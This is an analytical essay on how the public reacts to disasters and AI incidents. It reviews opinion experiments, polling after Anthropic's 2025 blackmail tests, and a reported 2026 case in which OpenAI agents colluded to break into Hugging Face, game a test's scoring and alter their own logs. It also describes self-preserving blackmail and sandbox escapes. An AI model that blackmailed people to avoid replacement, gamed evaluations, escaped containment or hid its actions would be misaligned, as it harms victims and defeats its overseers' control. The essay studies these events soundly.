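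| Event | Had the parties taken sides? | Did people agree on the cause and remedy? | How the parties responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima, in Germany | Yes, but the government changed sides | Largely, after that change | The gap in concern narrowed |
| Deepwater Horizon | Yes, on drilling | On the cause more than the remedy | Opposition rose overall; change in the gap unclear |
| California wildfires | Yes, on climate change | No | Votes changed mainly in Democratic areas |
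| Mass shootings | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Uber's fatal crash | No | Only in part | Not measured |

Nobody seriously doubted the harm in any of these cases, so undeniable harm can't explain the differences between them. It may still be necessary for a shared response, since people can more easily dismiss a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, but none of this research tested that inference.

Researchers have tested personal exposure much more thoroughly, usually by measuring distance. Proximity often makes reactions stronger. California's fires changed votes only in nearby areas, and Goebel and colleagues found that concern after Fukushima rose most among Germans who lived 50 to 80 kilometers from a reactor. But proximity doesn't reliably make the parties react alike, as the votes in Republican areas near the fires suggest. It can also have the opposite effect on people whose jobs depend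 on the industry responsible.

Researchers have partly tested whether earlier party positions matter. Hazlett and Mildenberger conclude that climate disasters make people more willing to act on climate change, but mainly in places where voters already believe in it. Nobody can compare how Californians would respond to the same fire with and without agreement among party leaders about the climate. Zaller's work on wars and price controls provides stronger evidence that agreement among leaders matters.

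German parties had argued about nuclear power for about 30 years, yet their supporters moved closer together once the government changed its position after a nuclear accident. This suggests that what leaders do after a disaster may matter more than what they said before it. The evidence comes from one country and one accident, so this is a promising idea rather than a general rule.

The role of clear cause and blame is also mostly inferred. It fits the contrast between wildfires, whose connection to climate change many Republicans dispute, and the Partygate video, which made even the governing party's supporters think less of their own side. But these cases differ in almost every other way. Researchers could test the effect of clear blame directly by describing the same accident to everyone, then telling a random half that investigators agreed on who was at fault and the other half that investigators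 disagreed.

### When does a disaster change policy?

The political scientist Thomas Birkland did much of the early research on focusing events. In his account, an event seldom changes policy by itself, but it gives organized groups a chance to press for something they already wanted. It therefore matters most where such groups have a proposal ready. For example, Congress had failed for more than a decade to agree on an oil pollution law, but it passed one in 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska.

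The German phase-out fits this account well. The Greens had wanted to close the country's reactors for decades, and 62% of Germans already favored a phase-out the summer before Fukushima. Merkel's government therefore had a ready policy and majority support for it. A change in public opinion is evidently not enough to change policy. Latré and colleagues note that Russia and China also saw large falls in support for nuclear power but kept their energy policies, although China paused new construction until it had new safety rules.

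Organized groups on opposing sides can also offset each other's efforts. After Sandy Hook and similar shootings, according to Newman and Hartman, gun control groups received millions of dollars in donations, while gun rights advocates pointed to surges in the National Rifle Association's membership. The United States averaged 8.4 mass shootings a year between 2014 and 2023, nearly five more a year than in the previous decade, but Baxter-King reports that they have not systematically led to stricter gun laws. Similarly, *Don't expect extreme weather to spur climate policy change* (Grossmann, 2023) describes research by Sam Rowan in which temperature shocks and natural disasters did not seem to produce climate reforms at any level of government.

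Birkland's work also suggests that opinion should shift most on issues people have thought little about, which would include AI before 2026. Evidence from the Fukushima accident offers little support for this. Latré and colleagues took the construction of new reactors as a sign that a country was already debating nuclear power, and support fell, if anything, more in countries that were building them.

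## What happens when experimenters show people evidence of AI risk?

Experiments on AI have mostly found that people's views shift toward what they read, as in the experiments on gun control and the minimum wage. But the AI experiments generally used broad claims about AI rather than a report that a particular model had misbehaved, and they provide little evidence on whether Democrats and Republicans respond differently.

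### Warnings about extinction

Some critics argue that warnings about human extinction distract the public from harm that AI already does, such as spreading misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 9,300 of them in the United States. A control group read nothing. Each of the other groups read five news headlines and the articles' opening lines on one topic, which was either AI causing a catastrophe, its immediate harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in style.

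People who read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the effect was 0.31 points. That is a smaller share of the scale and could be due to chance, given how many outcomes the researchers tested. Reading about catastrophe did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophe headlines thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but in the third they didn't.

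A few alarming headlines can slightly raise belief in a danger that most people consider remote. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples by ideology, but their main results combine left- and right-leaning participants, so the results don't show whether the two groups' beliefs changed similarly.

A 2021 experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found that people who read about AI as a "Pandora's box" supported it less than people who read about it as social progress. Adding pictures, including some of menacing AIs from films, made no difference. The gap between the two groups could come from the frightening text, the hopeful text or both.

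Belief in a danger may not make people act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that messages about existential risk were the least effective at mobilizing them in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children were the most effective. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk. They take the risk of extinction seriously and would presumably have preferred that message to work, which makes the result a little more credible.

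Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation is less convincing. They argue that reminders of death make people defensive, so most people will dismiss a message such as "everyone dies." If that were the main problem, the catastrophe headlines should not have raised belief at all. They also suggest that people engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives, which fits both results. They note that Google-style search data showed almost no interest in "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when news spread of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Only the timing links the two, but it suggests that a specific case can attract attention that general warnings don't.

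### News about AI's costs and achievements

The experiment that comes closest to testing whether it matters who reports bad news about AI was about AI and electricity. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans a short text about AI's environmental benefits or costs, from either a scientist or a journalist. A control group read neither.

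Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The control group's average was 8.5. Good news raised this by 20.5 points, and bad news lowered it by 29.4. Support for regulating AI companies, measured on a scale of the same length, rose by 5.4 points after bad news and fell by 4.2 after good news, though the fall could be due to chance. As with the corrections about immigration, people's beliefs changed much more than their policy preferences.

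Bad news about electricity also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. Good news about energy-saving technology in buildings made people more willing to pay for a chatbot. Brodeur and colleagues infer that consumers group very different technologies together as "AI." If so, an incident involving one company's model could damage the reputation of models that weren't involved.

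Bad news lowered the environmental rating by about the same amount whether it came from a scientist (28.4 points) or a journalist (30.4 points). Trust in the source could still matter, because the journalist was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions relied on scientists. The averages could also hide Democrats responding more to the scientist and Republicans more to the journalist. For example, if the scientist's text lowered ratings by 34 points among Democrats and 22 among Republicans, and the journalist's by 30 and 26, each messenger would have an average effect of 28 points in a sample with equal numbers from each party.

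Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, studied reactions to progress instead of risk. In spring 2024, they had 1,491 people from a nationally representative American panel read about advances in language, medicine and dating. Half read about AI and half about other science. People trusted the AI advances less, by 0.75 standard deviations in language, 0.23 in medicine and 1.22 in dating.

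These comparisons are hard to interpret because the two groups read about quite different things. For dating, one group read about romantic relationships with chatbots and the other about the brain chemistry of love. It is not clear what distrusting brain chemistry would mean. The experiment also had no group that read nothing, so it can't show that learning about AI lowers trust in it. The medical comparison is fairer, since one group read about an AI system for detecting cervical cancer and the other about a new treatment for ovarian cancer. The difference there came almost entirely from women, who trusted the AI system about 0.35 standard deviations less than the treatment, while men trusted the two about equally. Nikolova and Angrisani report differences by sex, age, race and personality, but not by party.

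### Working for an algorithm

People also learn about AI by dealing with it. In February 2023, the political scientist Yotam Margalit and a colleague ran a field experiment on an online job site where American workers do small paid tasks. More than 1,500 people completed it. Either an algorithm or a member of the human resources team decided whether each worker got a $3 task or a $1 task. In reality, the decisions were random and both tasks involved the same work.

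Having an algorithm as a boss did not change whether workers wanted algorithms to make public decisions, such as who gets parole or where police patrol, even among workers the algorithm had rejected for the better-paid task. Yet people working for the algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort, so they had noticed it. Perhaps they saw no connection between a bad experience with an algorithm at work and how a city should decide where to send its police.

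Reading expert comments about AI affected workers' views. Each worker rated eight comments by experts. Some workers saw comments that were mostly favorable to AI, others saw mostly critical ones, and the rest saw comments about fashion. Several days later, a different employer sent them a survey that seemed unrelated. Workers who had read favorable comments were 12 percentage points more likely than the fashion group to want AI to help decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, while those who had read critical comments were 8 points less likely. Neither kind of comment had much effect on views about parole, where most people opposed using AI from the beginning.

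Favorable comments persuaded people who started out skeptical of AI. Critical comments persuaded people who started out favorable but hardly moved the skeptics, who had perhaps heard such arguments before. If incident reports work the same way, they will mainly affect people who are not yet worried, which would bring the two groups closer together, as happened in Germany after Fukushima.

Democrats and Republicans in the experiment began with similar views on using AI in government. Margalit says in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* that this offers a chance to build a coalition across the political spectrum, though "perhaps only a temporary one." That caution is sensible because only 15% of the workers were familiar with ChatGPT at the time, and Democrats have since turned against AI companies. The result is good evidence that people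 can learn about AI without partisan resistance, but weaker evidence that this remains true today.

### A lecture at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a short talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe if its development went largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose two answers the researchers could match, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

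The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the medians are the midpoints of those ranges, so a few people moving up one range could shift the median by 20 points. The mean rose by only 6 points, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 chose a higher range and 6 chose a lower one, a split that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

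Something about the evening probably changed their answers, then, but it may not have been the arguments. People who are asked the same questions again after listening to a speaker for an hour can easily guess which answers the speaker hopes for. The researchers could have used a control group to separate the effect of the event from the effect of answering twice, for example by allocating seats by lottery and surveying the people who missed out. A later survey from an apparently unrelated organization, like the one in the field experiment, would also have reduced the pressure to please the speaker.

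The audience was not typical, and a control group would not have fixed that. Even before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who find the idea absurd don't usually attend a talk about it. Another 40 people answered the first survey but had no matching second one. If they were less impressed than the others, the true change was smaller than the surveys showed.

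Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised theirs and two lowered it. This fits Birkland's suggestion that opinion shifts most on issues people have thought little about. However, Kestin and Soares asked about earlier familiarity only after the event. People who had just changed their minds may have concluded that they had known little beforehand, which would produce the same pattern. The survey did not ask about party affiliation.

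### Which beliefs could an incident change?

An incident can persuade people only if it bears on something they disagree about. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied why guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show, disagree. They used language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort the premises by type. They then compared optimists with pessimists on whether AI threatens human existence, and identified "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled their other differences.

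| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes: what leads to what | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts: what will happen | 11% | 26% |
| Facts: what is true now | 39% | 19% |
| Values: what is desirable | 17% | 11% |

Definitions make up the rest. The two sides disagreed about current facts only half as often as expected, given how often they mentioned them. They disagreed about causes and forecasts much more than expected.

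Both sides of the argument over AI risk can accept that a model broke into a company's servers and still disagree about what will happen next, so an incident may not settle the argument. Koçak and colleagues compare Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers the danger manageable, with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligent AI is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop countermeasures as they go, while Yampolskiy argues that an existential failure would leave no second chance. If engineers caught the intruding model within days, LeCun could see a countermeasure that worked, and Yampolskiy could see a failure of control that happened to be survivable.

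Some guests also argued that AI lacks the drives that would make it dangerous, because people design it and it doesn't evolve. This optimistic premise looks more vulnerable. A model that attacked a company without being told to would be evidence against it, although an optimist could reply that the model was only pursuing its assigned task too literally.

Podcast guests are mostly experts and other prominent people, and the wider public may disagree about different things. Someone who can't read computer logs and distrusts the company may well doubt that the incident happened. Still, the results suggest that after an incident, pollsters should ask whether people believe the report, whether they expect such behavior to become more common as models improve, and whether they think engineers would catch it next time.

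### The missing experiment

Researchers do not yet seem to have published an experiment that shows people a specific case of AI misbehavior or varies who reports it. The closest work, by Brodeur and colleagues, concerns data centers' heavy electricity use rather than AI misbehavior. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* reports two experiments in Germany that contrasted AI's risks with its progress, but they examined how people judge AI as a source of scientific information.

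A useful experiment would vary both the evidence and its source. Some participants would read that a model had escaped from a test and broken into another organization's systems. Others would read an equally long expert warning that models could do this. Half of the participants in each condition would get the text from an AI company and half from university scientists, making four groups. A fifth group would read about something unrelated. To avoid deceiving anyone, the researchers would need a real incident that both the company and the scientists had described, preferably one few participants had heard of.

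The company and the scientists are good messengers to compare because Democrats have more trust in the scientists and Republicans have more trust in the company. If trust determines how much people learn from a report, each party should respond more to the messenger it trusts more. If both parties respond about equally to both messengers, polarized trust matters less than surveys suggest. Comparing the incident with the warning would show whether an actual event persuades people more than an expert's opinion that it could happen.

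Several weeks before reading the report, participants would answer questions about their party, their trust in each messenger and their views on AI, so that the report could not influence those answers. The researchers would measure belief, concern, policy support and salience immediately afterward and again a month later. They should also ask again about trust in the messenger, since the report could change it.

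The main obstacle is size. Suppose about half of people say yes to a question such as "Could an AI model act against its operator's instructions?" To compare how two parties respond to one version of the report, researchers need four groups, made up of readers and non-readers from each party. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the parties' responses is about 1/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 percentage points, that error must be about 2.8 times smaller than the difference, so

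n = (2.8 / 0.05)² ≈ 3,100

That comes to about 12,500 people for a single version of the report. The largest experiment by Hoes and Gilardi had 4,800 people in four groups. If each party made up two-fifths of the participants, the experiment could reliably have detected only a difference of about 13 points or more on a question like this.

The full design, with four versions and a control group, would need about 31,000 Democrats and Republicans. Researchers could use the earlier survey to compare people who had started with similar views, which would reduce the number needed to about 16,000 if people's first and second answers had a correlation of 0.7. Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, so an organization with enough money can reach that many people. The results a month later would be less precise, because effects fade and some participants drop out. If the difference between the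 parties had shrunk by half, detecting it would take four times as many people.

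## How did the public respond to reports that AI models blackmail?

Reports that AI models blackmail people in tests got wide news coverage in 2025, but no pollster seems to have asked Americans what they thought of the reports. Surveys from that summer and fall show that worry about AI was growing and that fewer than half of adults knew AI could resist being shut down. They don't show whether the blackmail reports caused any of the worry.

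### The tests

Anthropic published the first finding in May 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report released with the model. Researchers told the model to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The researchers also told the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

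Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the engineer's affair in 84% of runs even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and as sharing its values. It did so more often when they implied that the replacement had different values. When it could, the model tended to argue for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, so the researchers designed the scenario so that it could only blackmail the engineer or accept replacement. Anthropic concluded that the model did not seem to tend toward blackmail in ordinary use.

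In June, Anthropic reported similar tests of 16 models from several companies. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) listed blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, where the models could cancel an emergency alert, most of them took actions that led to a fictional executive's death. Anthropic called that setup "extremely contrived."

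The 84% is the share of runs of one test scenario in which Claude blackmailed someone, not the share of all conversations. If one real conversation in ten million put a model in the same position, an 84% rate would mean one case of blackmail in about 12 million conversations. That risk is negligible for any one user, but it would add up to 84 cases in a billion conversations. Nobody knows how often such situations arise in real use, and the tests could not measure it.

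### From report to headline

News articles generally told readers that the scenario was fictional, but several headlines did not. *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (Nolan, 2025) mentioned a "fictional test" in the first line of its summary, but someone who saw only the headline could reasonably have thought that a real engineer had been threatened. PC Gamer put the 84% figure in its headline and said further down that it "requires context."

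Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) had a more careful headline, since the test did show an ability. The article mentioned that the emails were fictional but said they were about the model's "creators," which makes the engineer sound like an Anthropic employee. VentureBeat opened its report on the June study by writing that models had shown a willingness to sabotage "their employers," then explained that the employers were simulated.

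The most misleading headline, Space Daily's *Claude tried to blackmail its testers in 96% of trials* (2026), came a year later. It named the testers, who were real people, as the target, although the article's first sentence correctly called the targeted engineer fictional. Someone reposted the article on the conservative forum Free Republic in August 2026, so this version was still reaching new readers more than a year after the study.

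Details also changed when people retold the story. Betsy Atkins, who chairs an advisory board at Google Cloud, said on Fox Business that every model had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to." In the blackmail test, however, the researchers had given the model access to the emails.

The use of humanlike verbs such as "threatened," which critics of AI coverage often object to, may not matter much. Hou, Hao and colleagues questioned 815 people in the United States before and after they read several pages about AI (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). Some read that nobody understands how the models "think," and others read the same passage with "the mechanisms behind them" instead. Such rewording had little or no effect on their views about, for example, whether humans could lose control of AI. But views changed substantially among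 the 97 people who read articles warning of catastrophe, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons.

Understanding that the threat was staged therefore probably influenced readers of the blackmail story more than whether the model was said to have "threatened" someone or "produced a threatening message." However, Hou and colleagues compared wordings in neutral explanatory articles and excluded anyone who did badly on a reading test, so people who skim headlines might respond differently.

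### Did the scenario force the result?

David Sacks was the most prominent critic of the tests. He was President Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency and later co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios* describes an interview about a year after the study in which he said the researchers had revised their prompt more than 200 times to get a headline-grabbing result. He argued that blackmail was the only logical response to the scenario and that the model was following instructions, not scheming.

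Anthropic's researchers had already conceded that they left the models little choice, and Nolan reported their point that models usually have other options in real use. But Sacks overstates the case by calling blackmail the only logical response. The model could have accepted its replacement, and it did not blackmail anyone in 16% of runs of the May test. Nobody had told it to threaten anyone, although the instruction to think about its goals pushed it toward doing so.

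If Sacks is right about the 200 revisions, the blackmail rates mean even less than they seem to, because revising a scenario until the model misbehaves produces a high rate. But the researchers would still have found a real flaw in the model, just as a software tester who needs 200 attempts to find a rare input that crashes a program has still found a fault in it.

The researchers also argued that similar behavior in different companies' models pointed to a fundamental risk rather than one company's mistake. The similarity does show that the problem wasn't peculiar to Claude. But it fits Sacks's explanation about as well as Anthropic's, because if the scenario left only one sensible move, as he believes, models from every company would have made it.

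Sacks's best point was that, a year after the study, nobody had seen a model blackmail anyone outside a test. That is better evidence about ordinary use than any simulation, although blackmail victims have an obvious reason to keep quiet. The researchers were mainly concerned about the future. They expected companies to give AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, specific goals and access to large amounts of private information, and they asked what such agents would do when something got in their way. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2025) shared this concern. He wrote that people had mostly confined the idea of AI pursuing its own harmful ends to science fiction, and he treated the simulations as evidence that the possibility was no longer so remote.

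According to Space Daily, Anthropic traced the behavior in May 2026 to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. A threat does the same harm to its victim wherever the model learned to make it, though some readers will find it reassuring that the model was imitating stories about AI and had no wish of its own to survive.

### Was it marketing?

Another objection concerns Anthropic's motives. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that in October 2025 Sacks accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture means that a company gets government to write rules that suit it. Sacks was not talking about the blackmail test specifically, and others in the administration had held similar views before Anthropic published it. According to Platformer's *The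 Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Vice President JD Vance suggested in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush their competitors. Anyone who believes that would expect Anthropic to publish alarming results whether or not its models were dangerous, so for them the blackmail report has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, which studies whether models behave as intended, has partly confirmed the suspicion. The team member told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers," with results visceral enough to make the risk real to people who had never considered it (quoted in Willison, 2026). The researchers evidently wanted a vivid story, so its vividness is no evidence that the danger is likely. But wanting to persuade people is different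 from wanting to sell them a product, and neither motive would make the result false.

The May system card also contains material that is hard to explain as marketing. Apollo Research, an outside group Anthropic hired to test an early version of Claude Opus 4, advised against releasing that version because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published the advice, which seems to have been against its own interest, even though it added that much of the result came from a flaw it had since worked to fix. The June study was less obviously damaging to the company, because it showed that competitors' models behaved just as badly. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) has since described four other kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud, so the researchers' case no longer depends on blackmail alone.

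### What people knew

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is the closest thing to a poll about the finding. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults from September 29 to October 5, 2025, about four months after the first headlines. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the results. Respondents saw a list of abilities and judged whether AI already had each one, would gain it later or never would. Just under half correctly answered that AI can already deceive humans. Even fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown, as Claude Opus 4 had done in the test.

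Most adults seem either not to have heard the blackmail story or not to have been convinced by it. Without an earlier survey, nobody can tell whether the share who knew had risen since May. Some people who answered correctly may have guessed or been thinking of a film, and some who answered "incorrectly" might have read about the test and decided, like Sacks, that a staged scenario doesn't count.

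People who knew more about AI's abilities were also more worried. Among those who scored highest on the full list of 16 abilities, 77% considered the risk of AI becoming impossible to control a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 52% of those who scored lowest. Learning what AI can do might make people worry, or worried people might read more about AI. The lowest-scoring group leaned Republican, which could suggest a partisan difference in awareness, but its members were also younger and less likely to have a college degree.

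### Concern between March and June 2025

YouGov (2025) happened to ask about AI before and after the blackmail reports. The share of Americans who were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37% in March to 43% in a survey of June 27–30. The June survey came about five weeks after the first headlines and days after coverage of the larger study. This timing is consistent with the reports having raised concern, but other views of AI also became more negative.

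| View of AI | March 2025 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that it will end the human race | 37% | 43% |
| Very concerned about dependence on technology | 45% | 50% |
| Very concerned about loss of creativity and drive | 44% | 49% |
| Very concerned about misleading deepfakes | 58% | 63% |
| Very concerned about less face-to-face contact | 41% | 46% |
| Do not trust it much or at all to give accurate information | 43% | 50% |
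| Expect its effects on society to be negative | 40% | 47% |

Concern about spending less time with friends rose almost as much as concern for the human race. A story about a blackmailing model might make people fear for the human race, but it gives them little reason to worry about time with friends, so most of the change probably had some broader cause. The comparison isn't exact, because the first row includes people who were only somewhat concerned.

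Chance could also explain much of the rise. The June survey of 1,112 people had a margin of error of about 4 points, and if the March survey was about the same size, the margin for a change between them is nearly 6 points. The rise in concern about extinction is therefore barely larger than that margin. If the June sample happened to include more people who dislike AI, every row would have risen together, so the rise in every row doesn't rule out chance.

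Opinion was also becoming more negative before the public heard about the blackmail test. The share who expected AI to harm society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March, 41% in April and 47% in June. The increase between April and June is the best evidence that the blackmail reports had an effect, because they appeared during that period. But other AI news from those two months could also have contributed.

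Stronger evidence would require a survey already under way when the news broke, as with the Partygate video. If YouGov had been interviewing people every day in late May 2025, a jump in concern about AI on the day of the first headlines would have been hard to attribute to anything else. Pollsters could also have asked the June respondents whether they had heard about the test, though people who had heard about it would have differed from the others in many other ways.

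These surveys show no sign that the reports divided the parties. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey from August, found that 43% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans expected AI's effects on society to be negative. However, it came before Sacks's best-known attacks on Anthropic, so it can't show whether Republicans followed his lead. Later surveys in the series are relevant to the incidents of 2026.

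### Reactions to Grok's sexualized images

A different kind of AI misbehavior provoked more obvious anger. In early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualized images of real women and children. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) is based on spoken answers to open-ended questions, collected from 1,087 adults between March 23 and April 3. Respondents were told that Grok had created and shared at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women and more than 23,000 of children, and were asked how they felt about this. The most common response, from 34%, was outrage and disgust, while 13% said they had not heard about it.

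Slingshot Strategies reports that these answers were more viscerally negative than any others in the survey and "crossed normal dividing lines," though it gives no percentages by party. If so, they differed from other opinions of Grok, which depended mostly on what people thought of Musk, a highly partisan figure. Harm to children may be one of the few things people condemn regardless of what they think of the person responsible.

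The 13% probably understates how many people had missed the story. The question did not ask whether they had heard of it, so the figure includes only those who volunteered that they had not. Someone who first learned of the images from the question could have been outraged and been counted among the 34%. The outrage is therefore partly a reaction to two shocking numbers in the question, not a measure of how the news had affected the country.

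Nobody has asked the public the same question about AI misbehavior that has identifiable victims and misbehavior that happens in a test. Bryson Gillette measured what people believed, while Slingshot Strategies measured how they felt just after hearing the facts. People plausibly react more strongly when there are identifiable victims, which would help explain why so few knew what models had done in the blackmail tests. But Slingshot's 1,087 respondents might also have felt strongly about the blackmail test if they had heard a summary of it.

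The same survey also gives a reason to doubt that there must be victims before people become concerned. When the researchers described an AI executive's prediction that the technology could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, 48% expressed fear or firm opposition to AI replacing workers, though none of that harm had happened yet. Trippenbach and colleagues found that messages about jobs and children mobilized people best, and suggested that people may respond most to dangers they can imagine affecting themselves or their families.

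The two cases also differ in who did wrong. People asked Grok to make the images, whereas Claude chose blackmail without anyone suggesting it. In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but that they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. The anger over Grok could reflect this greater fear of human misuse, the sexual content, or the involvement of children. If so, it would be little evidence that the public reacts differently to tests and real incidents. Researchers could separate these explanations by describing the same act to everyone, such as a model exposing an employee's affair, and telling a random half that the employee was real and the other half that the employee was invented.

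## How did people explain the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face?

Some experts and commentators thought OpenAI had lost control of its models, and others thought it had run a careless test. Some called the story a publicity stunt or objected that software can't intend anything. These explanations did not divide neatly by party. Many Americans probably had no explanation because they had never heard of the attack. Most participants in focus groups a month later had not heard of it, but the story alarmed both liberals and conservatives once they did.

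### What happened

On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an AI system acting on its own had broken into the company's servers over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several login credentials. The company found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. When it reported the attack to law enforcement, it did not know whose AI was responsible.

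OpenAI didn't know at first who was behind the attack either. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20 it found evidence that its own models were the attackers, and it said so publicly the next day. The models had been taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI thought they had broken in to steal the answers.

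On August 26, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published an outside investigation that corrected that account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices and report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 AI agents had used an improvised message board to help one another cheat on the test. Greenblatt (2026) reports that 700 of them joined the attack. The agents could already produce the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had not earned.

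### Lost control or poor security?

In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) reports that observers described the attack as the first real case of an AI escaping its makers' control, which researchers had long worried about. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if nobody could contain this one. One of the August investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

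Other experts saw a familiar kind of negligence. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and former OpenAI contractor, told Booth that sandboxes, the isolated environments in which companies test software, are "notoriously insecure." The sandbox in this case could connect to a service for downloading software, so it was never fully isolated. Operators of nuclear plants often disconnect high-risk systems from the internet entirely. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI "completely reckless" for weakening the models' safeguards, isolating them badly and monitoring them too loosely to stop them.

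OpenAI's August report supports much of this criticism. Forlini writes that the company's monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test, and that OpenAI conceded it might have responded earlier to some of the signs.

The two explanations are compatible. Poor security explains how the agents reached the internet, but not why hundreds of them then attacked another company or why some tried to alter the logs of their own actions.

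The experts disagree mainly about prevention. If weak isolation was the main problem, companies can fix it with methods that other industries already use. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will be enough as agents become more capable. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had escaped from sandboxes before, and that the company could not patch everything a creative AI might try. Booth also reports that OpenAI disclosed on July 20, the day before it admitted the attack, that it had shut down another internal model that had escaped its sandbox. Anthropic had disclosed in April that its model Mythos had gained unauthorized access, which the company discovered when the model emailed a researcher. Cutting the test off from the internet would probably have stopped the July attack, which is a good reason to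 do it, but this is weak evidence about what would contain a much more capable model.

### Can software mean to attack anyone?

Some people objected to the idea that a model had "gone rogue." Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, told Straight Arrow that this language lets a company blame its model for a badly run experiment. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes similar objections from Bluesky users. One argued that the only intent came from the instructions people had given the model. Another said the model wasn't sentient and had learned from hacker stories and science fiction.

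Casey Newton, who wrote the column, replied that a company under attack has little reason to care whether the attacker is sentient or where it got the idea. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the harm wasn't real, but it doesn't settle whether the models went beyond their instructions, which is a factual question unrelated to sentience.

The evidence on that question mostly favors those who see a loss of control. OpenAI had asked the models to find advanced ways of exploiting software, but nothing it has disclosed suggests that anyone asked them to attack a real company, and it describes the behavior as unintended. However, OpenAI's report leaves out the exact prompt, as Forlini points out, so outsiders can't check how far the instructions encouraged the models to succeed by any means.

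The attack is evidence against the belief that AI can only do what humans tell it to. But someone who holds that belief firmly can assume that an engineer told the models to break in. They might accept every published fact about the attack and become angrier at OpenAI without becoming more worried about AI.

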